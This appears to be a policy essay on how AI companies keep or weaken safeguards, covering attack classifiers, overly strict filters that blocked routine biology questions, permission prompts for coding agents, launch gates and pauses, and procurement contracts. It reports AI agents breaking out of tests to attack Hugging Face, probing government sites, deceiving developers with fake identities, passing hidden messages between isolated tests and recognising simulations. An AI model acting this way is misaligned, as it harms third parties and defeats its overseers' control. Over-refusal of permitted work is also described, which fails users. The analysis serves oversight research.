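| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Placed in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Built up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

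The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, and matched or beat it on three of the five types. It did much worse when the harm emerged gradually or the attacker invented a cover story, and a determined attacker would probably try both. Using the probe first, and Flash only for the roughly 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, gave a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

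"Overall error" also depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets, which engineering cannot settle. The team counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare and Google wants to block almost no harmless requests. The choice is sensible, and the researchers published it and tried others. But it is a product requirement written into the formula that sets the threshold, and a company could weaken its filter just by changing that weight.

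### Fable 5's deliberate false alarms

Cheap computing does not guarantee few refusals either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters it had deliberately made too strict. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sent the affected requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the filters cover a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to be surer of catching the dangerous ones.

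Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, believing the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Anthropic met its launch date by making the safeguard cruder and more restrictive, which also blocked people asking about their lab results.

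In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained it. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The fix required experts' time and careful writing more than computing. Anthropic said the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and risky research, but did not publish how many of these the classifier missed before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't rule out that some of the improvement came from weaker protection.

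After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has since reported that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters still trigger more often than those of the less capable Opus 5. A company may want a wider safety margin as the potential harm from misuse grows, which can cancel out the reduction in false positives from better classifiers.

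### A limited answer in place of a refusal

OpenAI has tried to make refusals less of a burden on users. Its older models judged what a user seemed to intend, then either answered in full or refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this went wrong, using two requests to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the request phrased as an engineering problem but refused one phrased a little more suspiciously, although both asked for the same information.

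Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to judge the safety of their answer more than the user's motive. During training, each answer to a sensitive question gets a score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is one multiplied by the other. For the firework question, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
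|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards, and advice on what to ask a supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the scores gives a clearly dangerous answer zero, however useful it is, and a bare refusal a low score. The model does best by offering whatever help is safe. But a very useful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would score 0.7 overall and beat the safe answer in the table, so the method depends on the grader marking borderline content harshly enough.

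OpenAI tested the idea by training two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and running them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored over one point higher for usefulness on a four-point scale, because they included warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused.

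Human reviewers broadly agreed when they judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the first model's. They found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%.

The gains were larger when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer on ambiguous prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On questions about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the controlled test is better evidence for the training method. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and a model graded most of the answers.

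Unlike most safeguards, safe completions can please users and reduce harm at the same time, and they don't rely on a separate check that someone could switch off to save money. But Yuan and colleagues still want a model to refuse when a user says outright that they want to blow up a building. More recent research, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

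### Approval prompts that people stopped reading

A safeguard can also fail because it requires too much attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can delete files and run commands on a developer's computer, so by default it used to ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and attributes this to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

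Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, partway through a coding session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

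In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions. Routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, a quick first stage decides whether to allow the action, and a second stage reasons about anything the first one flags. The published error rates show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
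|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

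When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the change was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. In the later study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Real developers may be more careful than the testers, who had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But even developers three times as good as the testers at spotting danger would catch only about 41%.

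Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich got less favourable results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. This is a second-hand account of a test on an earlier model. The researchers also deliberately varied how specific the user's instructions were, whereas Anthropic's study used obviously dangerous commands. Together, the results suggest that the classifier is much better at recognising an obviously dangerous command than at judging whether a vague instruction permits a risky one.

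Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It also stopped charging them for the classifier's computing, which removed one reason to turn it off. Its reasons for the new default included productivity as well as safety. The agent can work longer without stopping, and business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The product reason meets the third test for a veto, but the decision probably fails the fourth, because auto mode seems to protect the average user better than the approval prompts did. Developers can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes.

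### What a lower price does not change

These techniques help much more when people object to a safeguard's side effects than when they object to its purpose. At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden restrictions on helping users develop advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that after a backlash, Anthropic apologised, made the restrictions visible and warned that users might see more false positives for a while. Disclosure addressed the complaint about secrecy, but developers who want that help still can't get it, and a more accurate classifier would refuse them more reliably.

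Companies have rejected several safeguards that would have added little or no expense or delay. OpenAI held back its text watermark partly for fear of losing users, although Google's version needed negligible computing. A switch that let parents turn off Meta's AI companions would not have slowed conversations. Removing the instruction that told an xAI companion to be jealous would not have raised its running costs. In all three cases, making the safeguard more effective would have strengthened the objections to it.

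A classifier also enforces whatever rules its owner writes. Meta's leaked guidelines described romantic conversations with children as acceptable. If Meta had used them as the constitution for a classifier, Anthropic's method would have produced a fast, accurate filter that needed little compute and let those conversations through.

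## Which decision rules inside companies have held?

Zuckerberg's 2020 condition for changes to Facebook's News Feed was effective, whether or not it was a good rule, because staff knew in advance which measure mattered and one person had the final say. A company can protect its safeguards with the same kind of rule by setting a launch gate, which is a test or approval that a product must pass before release.

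A release gate needs a threshold set before the results arrive, because almost any result can look acceptable when a launch date is close. It also needs a named person with recognised authority to approve, block or override a release, who should not answer to the product team. Anyone who overrides the gate should have to record the decision and the reason, so that outsiders and later managers don't have to guess at the motive.

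A release rule should state in advance whether a model passes when its test result is too close to the limit to be conclusive. Suppose a company will not release a model that deceives users in more than 1% of test tasks, and a new model does so in 13 tasks out of 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the product team can argue that the model passed and the safety team can argue that it failed.

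The best evidence that a gate works is a release that it delayed or changed, because a company can write all of this down and still never stop anything.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised that deception, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), unreliability and personality problems could each block a launch, even if the only evidence was "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". Until then, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The promise included no thresholds or details of who would enforce it.

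For more than a year, outsiders had little evidence of whether such rules held. In summer 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to allow more safety testing. It was the model's second delay, according to Analytics Insight. Caution made sense because OpenAI could not have recalled the model after release, but the main worry was misuse by other people rather than the model's own behaviour.

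A much better test came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Deception was one of the faults that OpenAI had promised would block a release.

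The decision was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The public had not used GPT-6.1, so OpenAI was not responding to an outcry about the model. But it was under heavy criticism over other misbehaving agents, and may have calculated that another one would hurt it more than a delay. It released the next version, GPT-6.2, in mid-November. The safety report for that model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on a form of deception.

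The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of its promise. But GPT-6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so Jain could cite measurements. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had only a sense that something was off. OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would block a model because experienced testers were uneasy about it, even though users liked it, which was the situation that prompted the promise.

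How well a gate works also depends on its tests. GPT-6 Astra passed the tests that OpenAI chose but later did badly on those run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI gave it very hard security tasks with planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated this way in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Later that month, the institute reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, for example by inventing fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

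### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune (2026), and in the summer of 2026 the company had to decide how to interpret that commitment.

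| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Tests suggested that Astra might be Critical | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| Late September | Its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites | Training of its latest models |
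| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the two-week pause that the company announced on 18 August. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. The company stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

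The written threshold affected OpenAI's actions, but it does not explain the whole pause. According to OpenAI's chronology, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The finding about Astra led to a narrower restriction, though a reader of the framework might have expected a complete halt. Work on the model could continue wherever it met the new controls.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI confirmed the finding only on 1 September, more than three weeks later. It deserves credit for acting before it was certain, when waiting would have been easy to defend.

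The rule for restarting was much weaker than the rule for stopping. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework listed no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level. Instead, it worked out the requirements while Astra was waiting, decided it had met them, and released the model two days after saying so. The requirements may have been adequate, but a company that writes release conditions while preparing the release has a strong incentive to choose conditions it can meet.

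One of OpenAI's new rules covers cases where staff are unsure whether a security alarm is real. On 27 June, the company's security responders linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing. Under the new rule, when the monitoring system pages staff about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

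The rule could prevent most of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. If the agents had spread those actions evenly over 48 hours, they would have taken about 350 an hour. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so staff following the rule should halt such an attack after roughly an hour, before about 98% of the actions. This assumes that the monitors detect the problem immediately, but in July the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on that test.

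OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If Rasmussen's account of drift is right, the pressure to relax the standards will grow as more time passes since the attack.

By late September OpenAI had stopped training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In one incident, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

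### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI also has a safety check outside its management. In 2024 it gave its Safety and Security Committee the power, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, The Decoder reported. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair can attend all of the corporation's board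 meetings but may not sit on the board. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. California's attorney general obtained a separate memorandum, which JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises.

As written, this is the strongest arrangement any of these companies has described. It puts the decision outside the product team, and it allows for dangers nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds.

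The committee has also used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Court testimony from a named person is good evidence that the delays happened but much weaker evidence that they mattered, because the published extracts don't identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. Holding up a launch for two days to read a document would matter far less than sending a model back for retraining.

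The committee is also not fully independent. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee's members, all part-time, had dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's, although OpenAI had until late October to appoint another. Two new directors, who joined both boards, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The lawyers opposed the restructuring and may be inclined to see the worst, but OpenAI could easily correct these claims if they were wrong.

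A bigger concern is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard before the Hugging Face attack. In May, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents were exchanging messages between supposedly isolated tests. If nobody told the committee, its power to intervene was useless in the weeks when it could have done the most good.

A release review is in effect no safeguard if the overseers do not hear when it is overridden, which has reportedly happened at OpenAI. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article that draws on conversations with over 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how OpenAI's board discovered, before it briefly removed Altman in 2023, that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

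### Testing against the clock

A company can also require safety testing before launch but leave too little time for it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in one week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

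In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test OpenAI's new models, where they had previously had months. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Less time for testing need not mean fewer tests, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions in an afternoon. But automation helps least with faults that nobody has thought to write a question about, and people find those by spending time with a model. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, but some people who talked to it found it troubling.

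Much of this reporting rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the May 2024 launch comes close to a veto, because the release date reduced the time for tests that staff considered important. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned that month and said publicly that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His complaint was about priorities in general, not the length of tests.

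In October 2026, David Robinson made a similar complaint with more direct knowledge of launches, having helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argues that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than it should.

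Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with backup systems that stop a single human error from causing a disaster. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he did not think new rules and laws would be enough.

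OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both within the previous ten days. But two of its pauses came after agents had interfered with other people's systems, which is the kind of trial and error Robinson objected to. Cancelling GPT-6.1 was a better answer to his objection, because OpenAI acted before the model reached any customers.

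His essay is useful as a named insider's judgement of the culture. But the published accounts of it don't describe a launch where someone overruled a specific warning, so it can't establish that there was a veto.

### Microsoft's security rule and Recall

A US government review board criticised Microsoft's security culture after hackers working for China broke into officials' email accounts. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella wrote to all staff that when security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security", and that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

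The memo dates from 3 May. On 20 May Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows computers that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so users can search for anything they have seen. The company planned to ship Recall on 18 June, switched on by default.

Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall kept its record of the user's activity in an unencrypted database. Anyone who got malware onto the computer could copy the database, including text from private messages. One researcher published a tool that automated this.

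On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to open it, and that the company would add encryption. Six days later it postponed the general release. It then rebuilt the feature to keep sensitive data in a protected part of the computer, and released it widely in April 2025, about ten months late.

Public criticism almost certainly caused the redesign. The rule was already in force when Microsoft announced Recall, and it did not stop the company from presenting an insecure design with a launch date. Between the announcement and the June changes, only outsiders' knowledge of the product had changed. Microsoft said it made those changes because it had heard "a clear signal" from people even before the release.

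The rule may still have affected how Microsoft responded. Without it, managers might have shipped on time and promised to fix the problems later. Anyone arguing for a delay could quote the memo from Nadella, the chief executive, and a ten-month delay is a large concession for a flagship feature. A stronger claim about the rule's influence would require an internal document that cites it.

The memo stated a priority but lacked most of what a gate needs. It set no threshold and named no one with the authority to stop a particular product. An engineer who thought Recall's database was good enough could sincerely believe the team was already putting security first. Tying pay to security does not solve this, because a launch decision takes an afternoon and a bonus rewards progress over a whole year.

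### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's old policy had a clearer threshold. From 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. In February 2026, it rolled back that commitment and made any delay depend partly on whether it had a significant lead (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

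Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument has some force, because one company's pause does not stop others from building a dangerous model and may remove the most cautious developer from the competition. Openly withdrawing a promise the company no longer intends to keep also has some merit.

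But a commitment of this kind is most useful when it is hard to keep, as in a close race, where companies are tempted to cut corners. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so the new condition removes the commitment then. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead, so outsiders can't easily tell if the condition applies. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without a fixed threshold, risk could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm, which is very close to Rasmussen's description of drift.

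Anthropic never publicly invoked the old commitment as a reason to stop a training run, so nobody can say whether it would have held.

OpenAI's experience that summer is a small test of the argument about competitors. It paused alone, had its largest run back under way by the end of August, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A leading company could evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks, but this is little evidence that it could withstand a year-long one, where Anthropic's reasoning is most persuasive.

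### Meta automates its risk reviews

In 2019, Meta agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' privacy promises in the United States. The resulting order required Meta to assess and document the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. Meta built a large review process to comply, and its reviewers also looked for other harms, such as risks to children.

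In May 2025, NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would then confirm that it had met them. Human reviewers would no longer examine most changes unless the team asked or the project was new or complicated. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for novel and complex issues. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

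This change would preserve the threshold and the record, and might even improve them, since software applies the same rule every time and keeps a log. But decisions would be less independent, because the product team supplies the facts on which they depend. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes and software decides 900 of them. If the teams' answers understate the risk in 2% of those, 18 risky changes go out without a reviewer seeing them. This can happen even when teams are honest, because people who have spent months on a feature find it hard to imagine how a stranger might abuse it.

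The plan is still defensible. In this example, reviewers would examine 100 changes instead of 1,000, so they could spend ten times as long on each. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts also suggests that people who see a long run of harmless requests stop noticing dangerous ones. Whether the plan works depends on how well the questionnaire picks out the hard cases, which Meta could check by having reviewers examine a random sample of the automated approvals.

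Meta has not published how many launches its human reviews blocked or changed, so it is hard to tell how much protection they provided, and there is too little evidence to count them among the rules that have held. The chatbot guidelines that permitted "sensual" conversations with children date from the years when people still did the reviews.

### Could an error budget govern rare harms?

Google's engineers use a rule that stops a service's releases, with little argument, when the service has used up its "error budget". The budget is the gap between the service's reliability target and 100%. The target is deliberately set below 100% because perfect reliability would be too expensive. With a target of 99.9%, a service can fail 1,000 out of a million requests.

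The product team can use its allowance of 1,000 failures per period as it likes. If an update causes 300, it has 700 left. Once the service exceeds 1,000, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target, although it can still ship urgent fixes.

This rule has most of what a good gate needs. The threshold is set before any dispute starts, and monitoring software keeps the count. The rule also gives the product team a reason to care about reliability without pressure from other departments, because a team that ships carelessly loses the ability to ship.

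Some safeguards would fit this rule well. Azure, for example, lets a request through unfiltered when its content filter is too slow. A company that rents Azure's models could set a target of filtering 99.9% of requests. If engineers then made a change that caused more timeouts, they would use up their budget of unfiltered requests and have to delay their next release. Without the rule, the loss of protection might go unnoticed.

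The rule works much less well for rare and severe harms, partly because the budget would permit some of them. If ChatGPT had a target of no more than one dangerous answer a week for every million users, its budget would be 800 a week, since it has 800 million weekly users. No company would want to announce that it was allowing itself to give 800 people instructions for suicide. Any product this size probably gives some dangerous answers already, but failing to reach zero is different from treating the failures as an allowance to be used.

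Measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers is just as hard. If reviewers read a million randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a million. To show that it is below one in ten million, they would need to read 30 million without finding one. Some harms also take months to discover, and by then the company may have released several more versions.

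A company could instead set a budget for failures in tests it runs itself. It might send 10,000 simulated messages from people in crisis through the live product each week and allow 50 poor answers. If there were 80 in a week, far more than chance could explain, releases would stop. But the team might train the model to do well on the simulations, or the model might recognise them, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do.

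The only sensible limit on the worst events, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, is zero. OpenAI behaved roughly as if it had this limit when it stopped work after the attack on Hugging Face. But a limit of zero works only if somebody recognises the first failure. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents passing messages to each other but did not understand what it meant, so a count of serious incidents that month would still have been zero.

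## What can a buyer secure by contract?

A company can rewrite its own launch rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, but it normally needs the customer's agreement to change a signed contract. A hospital, council or army that buys an AI system can therefore make a safeguard a condition of payment. A powerful buyer can also demand fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

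### Terms that protect a safeguard

Suppose a hospital rents software that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Before the doctor sees a draft, a second model checks every drug dose in it against the recording. The hospital wants the supplier to keep that check for the whole contract.

The hospital needs a test with a pass mark, because a supplier that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could weaken the check and argue that what remained was appropriate. The hospital could keep 2,000 recordings that the supplier has never seen and allow no more than ten wrong doses. The supplier would have to give 30 days' notice before changing either model, so that the hospital could run the test again. If the new version got 30 doses wrong, the hospital would stay on the old one, provided the contract obliged the supplier to keep it running.

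The hospital also needs a log of which software version wrote each note and whether the check ran. In case the log is wrong, it needs a right to audit the supplier's systems. It also needs a right to suspend use without penalty. Otherwise, a hospital that finds a fault must either keep using the faulty software or pay for software it isn't using.

Enforcing these terms takes money and expertise. A large hospital group could run the test every few months, but a small clinic probably could not. A big supplier might also refuse to negotiate with a small clinic.

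A contract that sets only a speed target pushes the other way. Suppose the hospital pays £100,000 a month for 10,000 notes, and deducts 5% if fewer than 9,500 are ready within 30 seconds. The dose check is sometimes slow, so the supplier considers skipping it whenever it would make a note late:

| | Notes on time | Notes on time and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Check every note | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Skip the check when it is slow | 9,800 | 9,300 |

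Under the speed target, the supplier loses £5,000 a month if it checks every note and nothing if it lets 500 through unchecked. If the hospital counts a note as on time only when the check has finished, the supplier gains nothing by skipping the check. To meet the target, it then has to make the check faster or weaken it, so the hospital needs the test as well.

A fixed price creates similar pressure. If the supplier makes 3p profit on each note and the check costs 2p, dropping the check raises its profit by two thirds.

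### European, English and American rules

Public buyers can draw on the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which include a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter version for other AI, and a commentary on how to use them. The high-risk version largely follows the EU AI Act's requirements for such systems, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

England's health service has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their software. Each requires a named clinician to oversee safety. In the United States, the White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on how civilian agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Their strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety.

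| | EU clauses for high-risk AI | English clinical safety standards | US memoranda of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Supplier tests the system against known risks | Supplier and health organisation each write a safety case | Agency tests high-impact AI before using it |
| Changes | Supplier keeps its risk assessment up to date | Both assess the risks of each change | Agencies seek notice before a supplier adds AI features |
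| Records | System logs its own operation | Both keep a log of hazards and how they control them | Agency monitors performance |
| Failures | Supplier must correct them | Both must review safety incidents | Agency stops using the system, unless an official grants a waiver |
| Binding? | Only if the parties put them in a contract | Yes | Yes for agencies, but not for national security systems |

The hospital's contract would tie payment to completed safety checks, but none of the three does this. The EU clauses leave price and delivery to the rest of the contract, so a buyer could adopt all of them and still agree to a speed target that undermines them.

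The EU clauses also have the least legal force. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) states that it is a working document and not an official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticised earlier drafts because most purchases seemed likely to fall under the light version. A draft of the AI Act then proposed letting suppliers judge whether a use was high-risk, which would also have let them choose the less demanding contract. Others may still copy the clauses, since the IAPP and the Oregon State Bar both describe them as an increasingly reliable guide for private companies. No well-known case shows that the clauses changed a product or stopped a purchase.

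Doctors adopted software that failed to meet the English standards, even though the standards are binding. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on AI note-taking tools. It told health organisations to complete a safety case before using one, and warned that they could be liable if they used a tool that did not comply. That June, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to tell them that non-compliant tools were still in wide use. A purchasing standard protects patients only if somebody checks the software against it before doctors use it, and a doctor can start using a cheap subscription without involving the purchasing department.

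### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers also restrict their customers. Microsoft lets any Azure customer adjust how severe content must be before its filters block it, but customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off, and only those with their own Microsoft account team can apply. Microsoft runs the filters on its own servers, so it can enforce this rule without trusting the customer. The rule has a gap because any customer can choose asynchronous filtering, which may show harmful text before the filters catch it.

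Anthropic had much less control over the models it supplied to the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. Its monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only promises in a contract, and it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

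### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

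During talks about a new deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This order is also a federal purchasing rule, but it stops suppliers from adding their own limits.

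Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over decisions that belonged to the president and the American people.

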